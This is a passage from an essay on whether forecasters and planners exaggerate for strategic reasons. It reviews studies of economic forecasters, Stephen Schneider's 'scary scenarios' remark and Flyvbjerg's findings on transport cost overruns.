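The volunteers also had little reason to exaggerate. The project paid them the same few hundred dollars a year however accurate they were, and Moore and colleagues point out that the volunteers had less to gain from bold claims than experts who sell books or appear in the media. Public forecasters may want funding, attention or a change of policy, motives the experiments leave out.

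The evidence on such motives is mostly indirect. In 1999 the economists David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum studied twenty years of forecasts of American economic growth. They found that forecasters at the kinds of firm that gain most from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus, as one would expect if a lone correct forecast brings more attention than a shared one.

Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professional forecasters revise their economic forecasts too much, and that either honest misjudgement or strategy could explain this. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, favour misjudgement, arguing that forecasters put too much trust in information only they have.

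People who warn of harm can also have a motive to exaggerate. The climatologist Stephen Schneider, who later joined Ehrlich in offering Julian Simon new bets, told Discover magazine in 1989 that scientists seeking public support had to offer "scary scenarios". He added that he hoped they could be both effective and honest. His remark shows that he felt tempted to exaggerate, but not that he or anyone else did.

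Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues made the most direct accusation of dishonesty in 2002, after comparing the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimates in about nine out of ten projects, and were 28% higher on average across all projects. The estimates had not become more accurate in seventy years. They concluded that planners were lying to get projects approved, because honest errors would have gone in both directions and shrunk with experience.

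That conclusion needs more evidence. The thesis students had no project to sell, yet their errors also went mostly in one direction, and the finance chiefs kept giving narrow ranges after years of misses. Planners' private estimates would be better evidence because they could show whether the planners had expected the higher costs.
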